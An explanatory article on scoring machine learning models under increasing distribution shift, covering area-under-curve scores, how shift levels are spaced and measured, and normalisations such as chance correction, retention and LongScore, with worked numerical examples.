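# Combining performance under increasing distribution shift into a single score

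## Performance curves and the wish for one number

A machine learning model is trained on one set of data and used on another. Ordinary testing assumes that both come from the same probability distribution. The developer holds out a random part of the examples, trains the model on the rest, and uses accuracy on the held-out part to predict accuracy in use. This prediction can be badly wrong when the data in use differ systematically from the training data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call such a difference between the training and test distributions a distribution shift. Their examples include a recommender system trained on users in the United States and used in countries where tastes differ, and an image classifier trained on photographs and used on paintings.

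Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Evaluators divide OOD data further by kind and level of shift. A kind of shift is one way in which data can change, such as blur, a new hospital or longer inputs. A shift level is one tested amount of one kind of shift, and level 0 is unshifted data. These distinctions matter because no model handles every shift. Yu and colleagues point out that a model cannot generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that even the solvable shifts are hard to handle all at once. The term "robust", which means that a model's performance holds up under shift, is therefore not very informative unless the evaluator specifies which kinds of shift and how much.

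### The performance curve

Suppose a phone app sorts photographs into ten categories, and its developer trained it on sharp ones. Users' hands shake, so she wants to know how well the app sorts blurred photographs. She takes sharp test photographs whose categories she knows and records the share that the app sorts correctly. She then blurs the same photographs in small steps, recording the share at each step, until the blur obscures most of the picture. Plotting these shares against the amount of blur gives a performance curve, P(s), where P is performance and s is the amount of shift. P(0) is the clean performance. The curve usually falls, though rarely to zero. A blind guess among ten equally frequent categories is right one time in ten, so the chance level is 0.10.

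Published curves look much like hers. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that take an image and a question and reply in text, using the original images and seven strengths of blur, the last of which makes the outlines of objects unrecognisable. On RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell sharply as blur increased. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, ran a similar test with five blur levels and asked each model to predict its accuracy beforehand. Of 25 open models, 23 overestimated the drop, often predicting zero accuracy, whereas their actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing.

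The horizontal axis can measure many things besides blur. Fauzan and Surya's *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) simulates fog and murky water, lowering visibility from 250 metres to 1.95 metres in eight levels. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues' *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (2024) uses genetic and protein sequences, and its axis is the overlap between training and test data. Its framework, Spectra, splits a dataset repeatedly so that fewer and fewer test sequences resemble any training sequence. Spectra trains and tests the model afresh on every split, so each point on its curve comes from a separately trained copy of the same design, whereas all the points on a blur curve come from a single trained model.

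Security research has also used plots of this type. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness against the size of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker computes to make the model fail. Robustness had usually been measured at a single perturbation size. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025), Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues describe measuring task performance under increasing levels of shift as the standard procedure, but criticize it.

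Part of their criticism is that a performance curve mixes two properties, its height and its steepness. Carvalho and colleagues consider a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. With ten categories, its curve is flat at 0.10, so it is perfectly stable but useless. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a less extreme example. One model drops from 0.80 on standard data to 0.75 on shifted data, and another drops from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is more accurate on both test sets but loses almost three times as much accuracy. Which model is better under shift depends on whether the evaluator cares about height or steepness.

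Each point on the curve is also an average over all the test examples at that level, so some information is lost before anyone computes an area. In the RePOPE test of Zhou and colleagues, about half of the answers stayed the same through the whole blur sequence, and those answers remained more than 90% correct while overall accuracy fell. The other half accounted for the fall. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) raises the more general question of whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance across its subdomains.

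### Why evaluators want one number

Performance curves quickly become too numerous for anyone to choose a model by reading them all. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers in 213 settings, which comes to more than 43,000 results. Curves also don't always rank the models. If one model's curve lies above another's at every level, the first is better under that kind of shift and no score is necessary. But curves often cross, and then neither model ranks above the other until somebody decides how much a gain at one level is worth against a loss at another. Giving each model a single score means that any two models are either ranked or tied.

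The most obvious use for such a ranking is choosing a model. Yu and colleagues list selecting a suitable model from a pool among the benefits of OOD evaluation, particularly where training a new one would cost too much or the data are too scarce. *CreditAudit* (2026), which studies language models under changes in instruction style, recommends first shortening the list by using an overall grade to choose a robustness tier, then checking robustness on the benchmarks that matter for the application.

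Researchers who develop training methods have a similar need. Of the classifiers studied by Taori and colleagues, 86 had a robustness intervention, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarial examples. Researchers who add such an intervention want to know whether it helped. The difference between two scores is the shortest answer, but it may be the wrong one, because a method that merely makes a model more accurate overall will usually raise its accuracy under shift too.

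One number also makes it easier to track a field over the years. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, with 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels each and one summary score. They hoped to prevent researchers from changing the evaluation criteria or cherry-picking results. With 75 separate results to choose from, an author can nearly always find a few that improved.

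Finally, a developer may want a release criterion. A rule such as "Release the model only if its score is at least 0.70" can be written into a contract or an automatic test, and it leaves no dispute about whether the model passed. But Yu and colleagues also want evaluation to establish where a model can work, including the types and degrees of shift it can tolerate, and a single number is little help with that.

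### Four choices behind every score

An evaluator has to make four choices to reduce a set of curves to one number. Copying a formula from an earlier paper also means making these choices, but less visibly.

1. How to measure the amount of shift. The values on the horizontal axis may be the width of a blur filter, visibility in metres, overlap with the training data, or simply the ranks 1 to 5. Carvalho and colleagues observe that for adversarial perturbations the usual measure is the mathematical size of the difference between the original and the altered input, while differences in visual style or meaning may have no common measure at all. Spacing is part of this choice. Kim and Moon picked their blur levels in a pilot with three models so that accuracy would fall in roughly even steps.

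2. What to divide performance by. The evaluator can leave performance as it is, divide it by the model's own clean performance, or divide it by the results of a reference model, a fixed model that serves as a yardstick for all others. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) plots error where others plot accuracy, and divides the error under noise by the error without noise so that curves from different datasets share a scale.

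3. How to weight the levels, and over what range. The shift range is the interval of shift that enters the score. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, call its two ends an experimental choice. They stopped at a perturbation strength of 0.3 because many undefended classifiers have difficulty with images at that strength. Inside the range, equal weights treat heavy blur as just as important as light blur.

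4. How to combine kinds of shift. A model has one curve for blur, another for noise and perhaps another for fog. The evaluator may average the resulting scores, weight them by how common each kind is, or keep only the worst.

*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting where moving agents will go next), involves many of these decisions in a single score. For each part of the data, it takes the ratio between a reference model's result and the tested model's. It combines these ratios with a geometric mean, then averages over several performance measures and again over the shifted benchmarks. This gives each model one score for each of two aspects of robustness. Each step has a sensible alternative, and the alternatives may not rank the models in the same order.

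### The area score

The simplest score for one kind of shift takes the scale of shift as it stands, leaves performance undivided and gives equal weight to every part of the range. It is the area under the performance curve divided by the length of the shift range:

$$\text{area score} = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S P(s)\,ds$$

Here S is the largest shift in the range. Dividing the area by S gives an average, so a flat curve at 0.80 scores 0.80 regardless of the range's length. Kunhardt and colleagues use the same expression for adversarial perturbations, but also divide by clean accuracy.

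In Spectra, the area under the curve is the main result used to compare models. Ektefaie and colleagues report an area of 0.86 for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin. Performance in that test is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen resistant sample above a randomly chosen susceptible one. The curve starts above 0.9 and ends at 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

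Evaluators test only a handful of levels, so they have to estimate the integral. A common method is the trapezoidal rule. It joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines, which cuts the area into upright strips with sloping tops. The area of a strip is the mean of its two heights times its width, and the strips add up to the total. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) writes out this sum for adversarial perturbations, with clean performance as the first height. For tested amounts of shift s₀ = 0, s₁, …, sₙ = S it reads:

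$$\int_0^S P(s)\,ds \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_{i-1})+P(s_i)}{2}\,(s_i-s_{i-1})$$

The following example illustrates the rule using three hypothetical models, A, B and C, with invented accuracies. Each model sorts images into ten equally frequent classes, so chance accuracy is 0.10. Each is tested under one kind of shift, such as blur, at levels 0 to 4.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
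|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Model A starts high, and its performance drops by a larger amount at each of the first three steps, then by the same amount at the last step as at the third. Model B starts 0.20 lower than Model A but loses only 0.15 over the whole range. Model C's performance stays constant through level 2, then falls to chance within two steps.

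If the levels lie one unit apart, every strip has width 1 and its area is simply the mean of two neighbouring accuracies. For model A the strip between levels 0 and 1 has the area (0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925. The other strips follow in the same way:

| Model | Levels 0–1 | Levels 1–2 | Levels 2–3 | Levels 3–4 | Total area | Area score (total ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 2.975 | 0.744 |
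| B | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 2.815 | 0.704 |
| C | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.325 | 2.975 | 0.744 |

The divisor is 4 because that is the width of the range from level 0 to level 4, even though five levels were tested. Before rounding, A and C tie at 0.74375, and B comes last at 0.70375.

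## How the amount of shift is measured

The tie between models A and C depends on the assumption that the levels lie one unit apart, because the spacing of the levels on the horizontal axis determines the widths of the strips. An integral is therefore meaningful only if the step from level 3 to level 4 is comparable with the step from level 0 to level 1. Evaluators may number the levels by severity, use a physical or task parameter such as noise variance or input length, compute a statistical distance between datasets, or judge for themselves which data are near or far from the training data.

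### Severity levels

When a designer sets four levels of blur, numbered 1 to 4, each level is blurrier than the one before, but the numbers don't show by how much. Treating the levels as equally spaced is an extra assumption, and the ranking of models can depend on it.

Suppose that levels 1 to 4 in the running example are blur filters 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. With filter width as the axis, the levels lie at distances 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the strips have widths 1, 1, 2 and 4. Model A's area score becomes

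$$\frac{0.925\cdot 1+0.850\cdot 1+0.700\cdot 2+0.500\cdot 4}{8}=0.647$$

The same calculation gives 0.679 for B and 0.588 for C. Model B moves from last to first, although the models' answers are unchanged, because the strip between levels 3 and 4, where B is the most accurate model, now makes up half of the range instead of a quarter.

The strips also show how far the spacing has to change before A and B swap places. A leads B by 0.18 in the first strip and by 0.12 in the second, ties with it in the third, and trails by 0.14 in the last. If the first two gaps are one unit wide, B overtakes A as soon as the last gap is wider than 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1 units. The width of the third gap makes no difference. With a suitable spacing, any of the three models can come first:

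| Distances of levels 0 to 4 | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.744 | A and C |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.647 | 0.679 | 0.588 | B |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.708 | A |
| 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.825 | 0.723 | 0.847 | C |

If one model is at least as accurate as another at every level of shift, no spacing of the levels can give it a lower score. Checking whether the models' accuracy curves cross is therefore useful before debating how to space the levels.

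Some designers space the levels by their effect on accuracy, as Kim and Moon did when they used three pilot models to choose their blur levels. Each step then lowers the accuracy of those three models by roughly the same amount. This is a sensible unit, but different pilot models would have led to different levels, and a new model that resembles the pilot models will have a nearly straight curve because of how the levels were chosen.

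### Physical and task parameters

Even when a parameter has a unit, such as filter width in pixels, the evaluator can usually express it on several scales, which space the levels differently. Engineers describe the strength of random noise, for example, by its standard deviation or by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If levels 1 to 4 have standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the levels are equally spaced and A beats B by 0.744 to 0.704. The same noise has variances of 1, 4, 9 and 16, and on that scale B beats A by 0.682 to 0.655.

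Fog has the same problem. Fauzan and Surya's eight visibility levels run from 250 metres down to 1.95, each about half the one before. On an axis in metres, the first halving takes up half the range and the last less than 1%. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, each halving takes up a seventh. For input length, going from 8,000 to 9,000 words is as big a step as going from 1,000 to 2,000 if the evaluator counts words, but a much smaller one if she counts doublings. The choice of scale needs a reason from outside the test, such as how visibility or input length varies in use.

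Shift is a difference from the training data, so a parameter that describes only the test data, such as a rotation angle, does not measure it directly. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits rotated by various angles. In one of their examples the training angles were 30 to 75 degrees, and the networks' ability to handle new angles differed substantially between 15 degrees and 0. The upright digits are more shifted, because they are 30 degrees from the nearest training angle, while the digits at 15 degrees are only 15 degrees from it. Over a wider range, distance from the nearest training angle is also unreliable, because a rotation of 360 degrees changes nothing, and at 180 degrees an 8 looks much as it did before while a 6 looks like a 9.

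### Statistical distances between datasets

A statistical distance compares the training data with the test data directly, so it can also cover shifts that have no parameter, such as a new hospital. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) uses two such measures because it distinguishes two kinds of shift. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, such as when users of the photo app take more pictures at night. Concept shift is a change in the correct labels for given inputs, such as when users file tomatoes under vegetables but the training data had them under fruit.

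For covariate shift Zhang and colleagues use the discrepancy distance. Take any two classifiers and find how often they disagree on the training inputs and how often on the test inputs. The distance is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce:

$$\text{disc}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{train}}[h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)]-\Pr_{\text{test}}[h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)]\Big|$$

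H is the set of classifiers that the evaluator allows, and "sup" means the least upper bound, which here one can read as the maximum. If H contains every possible classifier, the distance reduces to half the total difference between the two probability distributions. For inputs that fall into separate types, this is

$$\text{disc}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\big|p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)\big|$$

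It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose 60% of the app's training photographs show daylight scenes, 30% indoor scenes and 10% night scenes, while users' photographs are 30% daylight, 30% indoor and 40% night. If each kind of scene counts as one type of input, the proportions differ by 0.30, 0 and 0.30, so the distance is 0.60/2 = 0.30. Two classifiers that disagree on every night photograph and agree on all others disagree on 10% of the training photographs and 40% of the users' photographs, so their disagreement rates differ by the full 0.30.

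Unlike severity levels, this distance has a proven connection with performance. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model's error on the test data is at most its error on the training distribution plus the covariate shift plus the concept shift (the smaller of two versions explained below). If the labels stay the same and the app is as accurate as before on each type of scene, the change in users' habits can lower its accuracy by at most 0.30. In the running example, model C's accuracy falls from 0.95 at level 0 to 0.10 at level 4, so if blur doesn't change the correct labels, the distance between those levels must be at least 0.85. The theorem only gives an upper limit on the loss, so a model may lose no accuracy even when the distance is large.

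If every possible classifier is allowed, the distance is also far too sensitive for measuring blur. Even a slightly blurred photograph is almost never identical, pixel for pixel, to a sharp one, so the distance would be close to 1 at level 1 and could barely increase at levels 2 to 4. A useful axis requires a smaller set of classifiers or a coarser description of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance by training pairs of neural networks to maximize the difference between the two disagreement rates. The result depends partly on the network design and on how well the training goes.

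Their measure of concept shift is the share of inputs to which the training data and the test data would assign different labels. The share can be computed over the training inputs or over the test inputs, and they give both the smaller and the larger figure. They applied these measures to NICO++, their own collection of about 232,000 photographs of objects in different surroundings, and to five older image collections:

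| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller figure | Concept shift, larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 |

NICO++ and PACS, which mixes photographs with artworks, have practically the same covariate shift, since their values differ by 0.013, which is less than the reported spread of either. But the concept shift in PACS is almost three times as large. An axis that measured only covariate shift would put the two datasets side by side, even though they test a model differently. A model can hardly learn a new labelling rule from data that follow the old one, so an evaluator who combines both datasets in one curve can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from a fragile model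 or from a change in the labelling rule.

The concept-shift figures are probably too high. The true labelling rule isn't known for every image, so Zhang and colleagues substitute a network trained on each side of the shift. When one of these networks mislabels an unfamiliar kind of image, the mistake counts as a difference in labelling, even though covariate shift may have caused it.

Shift can be measured between tasks as well as between inputs. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score for systems that write small programs from English instructions. Each test task has a reference program, and the task's domain distance is the difference between that program and the most similar solution to a training task. The distance is 0 if the task was in the training set and 1 if the programs have nothing in common. For example,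 programs that search Google are 0.297 away from programs that also save the results to a file, and 0.789 away from programs that play a YouTube video.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues then weight performance by the exponential of ten times this distance, and later take a square root. Other things being equal, a task at distance 0.9 contributes about 55 times as much as a task at distance 0.1 on which the system does equally well. With a five in place of the ten, the factor would be about 7. So fixing the ends of the distance scale at 0 and 1 doesn't settle how much more a far task should count than a near one. They chose the constants from trends in their experiments. One advantage of their distance is that it doesn't depend on the systems' inner workings, so two systems trained on the same tasks face the same distances.

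### Distances in a model's own feature space

Many researchers instead measure distance in a model's features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Features are attractive because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar features. But each network computes different features. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, point out that the scale of a feature space is arbitrary and can change even when the same method is run again from a different starting point. They therefore divide all distances by the distance from the training data to the nearest points that the model misclassifies, which also depends on the model.

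Such a division doesn't change the area score, which already divides by the length of the range. The relative spacing of the levels still differs between models. Suppose the levels lie at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in model A's features and at 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 in model C's. A then scores 0.647 and C scores 0.847, although they tie on a common, equally spaced axis. The last strip, where A does worst, takes up half of A's range, while the first strip, where C does very well, takes up half of C's. C scores higher because light blur changes its features a great deal, which is not a good reason for a higher score. Stopping every curve at the same multiple of the reference length doesn't help either, because the models would then be averaged over different ranges of blur.

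Hand's *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) made a similar objection to the area under the ROC curve, one of the most widely used scores in machine learning. This area is the ranking probability that Ektefaie and colleagues used in their tuberculosis test. A model in that test gives each sample a number, and the user chooses a threshold above which a sample counts as resistant. A lower threshold catches more resistant samples but raises more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

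Users rarely know this cost ratio exactly, so it seems reasonable to average a model's losses over many possible ratios. Hand showed that the area under the ROC curve corresponds to such an average if the user always picks the best threshold. But the weight of each ratio depends on the distribution of the model's own scores. Two models may therefore be evaluated mainly at different ratios, such as one where missed cases matter a lot and one where they matter little. Hand considers this nonsensical, since the costs depend on the problem and not on the classifier. He compares it to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

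In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that the problem comes from assuming that the user chooses the best threshold. If the user instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen sample, and all cost proportions are equally likely, the expected loss falls linearly as the area under the ROC curve grows. The area's interpretation as a probability of correct ranking was never in doubt. The reply works because its weighting is the same for every model. An area over each model's own feature distances has no shared weighting unless the evaluator provides one, for example by computing all distances with a single fixed network that is not among the candidates.

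Distances in a model's own features do not reliably predict its performance. Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks and measured how easily a classifier could tell the features of training inputs from those of test inputs. This measure was of limited use in predicting accuracy on the test inputs, and networks could do well even when the two sets were easy to tell apart. Mehra and colleagues found that, for one training method, accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across test sets at the same distance. Plotting performance against distance then gives a band of points, so the area under the curve depends on which test sets the evaluator includes. Distances in a shared feature space have this problem too, because two test sets can be equally far from the training data and still have little in common.

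### A judged ladder from near to far

When the evaluator has neither a parameter nor a convincing distance, she can still arrange the tests from near to far by judgement. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this for probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of a language model. Their probes estimate how likely it is that the model's answer is correct. The test data stayed the same while the training data moved away from them in five steps:

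1. training data from the same dataset as the test data
2. a mixture of other datasets, some with the same task and some with a different one
3. a single other dataset with the same task
4. several datasets with a different task
5. a single dataset with a different task

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes, most of them on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were question answering and summarisation, and every probe had the same number of training examples. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 1 is the best possible detection of unreliable answers and 0 is chance. On datasets with short answers, several methods exceeded 0.6 at the first step for Llama, but none exceeded 0.35 from the third step on. The probability that Llama assigns to its answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. For long answers, the trained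 probes were mostly near chance as soon as the training data came from elsewhere.

The conclusion depends heavily on which steps of the ladder are tested. One method that combines a probe with the baseline scored 0.58 for Llama at the first step, 0.59 at the second and −0.14 at the third, so a test that stopped at the second step would have shown no loss under shift. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers on such probes and found that 54% tested only one type of shift, and that no two used the same combination of datasets. Some of the disagreement about whether probes are robust may therefore come from papers testing different parts of the ladder.

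The results don't always fall from one step to the next. The probe that held up best for Llama on short answers scored 0.63, 0.46, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.32. Of the eleven trained methods, seven improved between the third and fourth steps for Llama, and five did for Gemma. Chance could explain some of these improvements. In repeated runs of that probe at the fourth step, the results had a standard deviation of 0.05 when averaged over three datasets, so the 0.09 rise from 0.26 to 0.35 isn't conclusive by itself. For Gemma, however, the same probe's score rose from 0.11 to 0.30.

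A likely reason is that the fourth step changes two things at once. The different task should hurt the probe's performance, but training on several datasets instead of one may help it. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including data variety, answer length and task difficulty. The degrees only put the settings in order, and that order is open to dispute.

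If the levels are equally spaced, putting the inner ones in the wrong order doesn't change the area score, because the trapezoidal rule gives them all the same weight. For example, swapping the third and fourth levels leaves the best Llama probe's score at 0.386. With unequal spacing, the swap would change the score. The score is valid as a weighted average over five settings, but calling it an area under a curve wrongly suggests that someone has measured the amount of shift.

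A rise in accuracy can also be real. If a developer trains a model mostly on slightly blurred photographs, the model may be more accurate at level 1 than on sharp pictures, because level 1 is closer to its training data. The evaluator's level 0 is then not the unshifted data, and she should move the starting point of the axis. Sorting the levels by measured accuracy would make every curve fall by construction, and sorting them separately for each model would again give the models different axes. It is better to fix the order in advance, repeat the runs to see whether the rise persists, and look for a second factor that changed along with the intended one.

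## What performance is divided by

An accuracy of 60% under heavy blur is a large drop for a model that classifies 95% of sharp photographs correctly, but almost no drop for one that classifies 62% correctly. It is also further above chance with ten categories than with two, where a blind guess is right half the time. Evaluators therefore often normalise performance, which means expressing it relative to, for example, the chance level, the model's own clean performance, the best attainable performance or the errors of a reference model. Some normalisations leave the ranking of models unchanged, while others can reverse it.

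### Subtracting the chance level

The usual chance correction subtracts the chance level c from the accuracy and divides the result by the distance between chance and perfect accuracy:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(s)=\frac{P(s)-c}{1-c}$$

A perfect model scores 1, a guessing model scores 0, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score. With c = 0.10, the area score falls from 0.744 to 0.715 for models A and C, and from 0.704 to 0.671 for model B. The order can't change, because the correction applies the same subtraction and division to every model's score.

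Correcting for chance can change a ranking when the combined tests have different chance levels. An accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0.50 on a yes-or-no test but 0.72 on a ten-class test. Each percentage point of accuracy counts 1.8 times as much on the yes-or-no test because the gap between chance and a perfect score is 0.50, compared with 0.90 on the ten-class test. Suppose model X scores 0.85 on the yes-or-no test and 0.50 on the ten-class test, while model Y scores 0.75 and 0.62. Y has the higher plain average, 0.685 against 0.675, but X has the higher corrected average, 0.572 against 0.539.

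The right chance level can be higher than one divided by the number of classes. If 70% of the photographs show people, an app that always answers "person" is right 70% of the time. A language model may also answer correctly without reading the text it is supposed to take the answer from. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) test how well language models cope with increasingly long inputs. They ask each reading question once without any document and discard it if the model's answer scores above a threshold. One of their example questions, about a military campaign of 135 BC, is one that a model can answer correctly from memory. A longer document would hardly affect such answers, so keeping these questions would make the performance curve flatter than the model's reading ability warrants.

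### Dividing by clean performance

Retention is the area score divided by the model's own clean performance:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{area score}}{P(0)}=\frac{1}{S\,P(0)}\int_0^S P(s)\,ds$$

In the running example, retention is 0.783 for A and C and 0.938 for B, so B moves from last place to first.

This is the correct answer if the question is what share of its clean performance a model keeps on average. A developer might ask that when deciding whether to spend money on removing blur or on training a better model. Removing all blur would raise A's average accuracy by 0.206 but B's by only 0.046. But B's small loss matters little to someone choosing between the two apps if B is already wrong about a quarter of the sharp photographs.

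Since clean performance is in the denominator, retention favours models that are poor on clean data. A useless classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect retention of 1.0. This case is obvious, but milder ones are harder to notice. The table below adds three models to the original ones. The first is model A with a fault that makes it guess at random on half of all photographs. The second is model A with its accuracy on sharp photographs lowered from 0.95 to 0.75 and nothing else changed. The third is the classifier that always gives the same answer.

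| Model | Clean accuracy | Area score | Retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.757 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| C | 0.950 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.757 |
| A, guessing half the time | 0.525 | 0.422 | 0.804 | 0.757 |
| A, worse on sharp photographs | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Same answer every time | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | undefined |

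Guessing half the time makes model A much worse at every level except the most blurred one, where it still loses 0.15, and yet its retention rises from 0.783 to 0.804. The last column corrects this by subtracting the chance level from both the area score and the clean accuracy:

$$\text{chance-corrected retention}=\frac{\text{area score}-c}{P(0)-c}$$

Subtracting chance accuracy c from both the numerator and the denominator fully removes the effect of guessing. If a model guesses on a share λ of the photographs, its accuracy becomes (1 − λ)P + λc, so its margin over chance shrinks from P − c to (1 − λ)(P − c). The factor 1 − λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For a model that always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, which is appropriate because that model has no performance above chance to retain.

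However, chance correction does not restore A's lead over B, and it still gives a higher score to the version of A that is worse on sharp photographs. That version is no better than the original at any level, but its corrected retention is 0.952, compared with 0.757 for the original. This happens because, with five equally spaced levels, clean accuracy has a weight of only one eighth in the area score but makes up the whole denominator of retention. Lowering it by 0.20 reduces the area by 0.025 and the denominator by more than a fifth.

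The correction also makes scores unstable for models close to chance. A model with a clean accuracy of 0.12 and an area score of 0.115 has a corrected retention of 0.015/0.02, or 0.75. If the clean test contains 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the clean accuracy is about 0.01, so another sample might well give 0.11 or 0.13, which would change the score to 1.5 or 0.5. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting retention only for models that exceed chance by a margin fixed in advance.

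Researchers who measure error instead of accuracy often divide the error under shift by the clean error. In the running example, A's average error is 5.1 times its clean error and B's is 1.2 times its own, so B again comes first. But the error ratio and the accuracy ratio can rank models differently. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.90 keeps 92% of its accuracy, while its error grows fivefold. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70 keeps 88% of its accuracy, and its error grows by only half. The first model therefore looks more robust by the accuracy ratio but less robust by the error ratio.

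### Language models and longer inputs

*100-LongBench* shows how much a division by clean performance can matter in practice. Yang and colleagues define a model's base ability as its average score on short inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their LongScore at length l is the relative change from there:

$$\text{LongScore}_l=\frac{S_l-\text{base ability}}{\text{base ability}}$$

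where S_l is the model's score at length l. Adding 1 to a LongScore gives the share of base ability that the model keeps at that length. Using three short lengths instead of one makes the divisor less noisy, which is a sensible precaution for any ratio of this kind.

Yang and colleagues want to compare methods for extending a model to longer inputs. Ideally, researchers would apply each method to the same model, but that is often too expensive, so they compare different models whose abilities differed before the extension. On a counting task, for example, Llama-3.1-8B does worse than Qwen-2.5-7B on short texts and better on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Qwen has the higher average over all lengths.

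They illustrate the effect of the new score with results on RULER, an older benchmark built from artificial tasks. Base ability in this comparison is the score within 4,000 tokens, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Base ability | Average over lengths (rank) | Average LongScore (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion parameters | 96.5 | 88.2 (1) | −8.6 (2) |
| Yi, 34 billion | 93.3 | 86.3 (2) | −7.5 (1) |
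| Phi-3-medium, 14 billion | 93.3 | 79.1 (3) | −15.1 (4) |
| LWM, 7 billion | 82.3 | 70.8 (4) | −13.9 (3) |

Both pairs of neighbours swap places. Yi and Phi-3-medium have the same base ability, so the large difference between their LongScores comes entirely from the longer inputs, and the plain average shows it equally well. LWM's lead over Phi-3-medium on LongScore is less convincing, because LWM scores 11 points lower on short inputs and 8 points lower on average over the lengths. These figures give someone who needs a model for long documents no reason to choose LWM. A researcher studying extension methods could take the swap as a hint, but the two models also differ in size and claimed input length.

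Yang and colleagues consider LongScore free of the influence of base ability. Dividing by base ability removes that influence only if a better model would lose the same percentage of its performance as a worse one. Fitting a trend to many models could test this assumption.

### Scoring only the items answered correctly at first

Another way to allow for clean performance is to keep only the test items that the model answered correctly without shift, and to report the share of them that it still answers correctly under shift. Every model then starts at 1, and the evaluator doesn't have to divide accuracies at all. The result resembles retention at a single level, but it is usually lower:

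$$\Pr(\text{right at } s\mid\text{right at }0)=\frac{P(s)-g(s)}{P(0)}$$

Here g(s) is the share of all items that the model got wrong at level 0 and right at level s. Such gains are common, because a small change to an input can change a borderline answer in either direction. Suppose light blur makes model B lose 6% of all photographs and gain 5%, so that its accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.74. It keeps 0.74/0.75, or 98.7%, of its accuracy. The conditional score is only 0.69/0.75, or 92%, because it includes the losses but not the gains.

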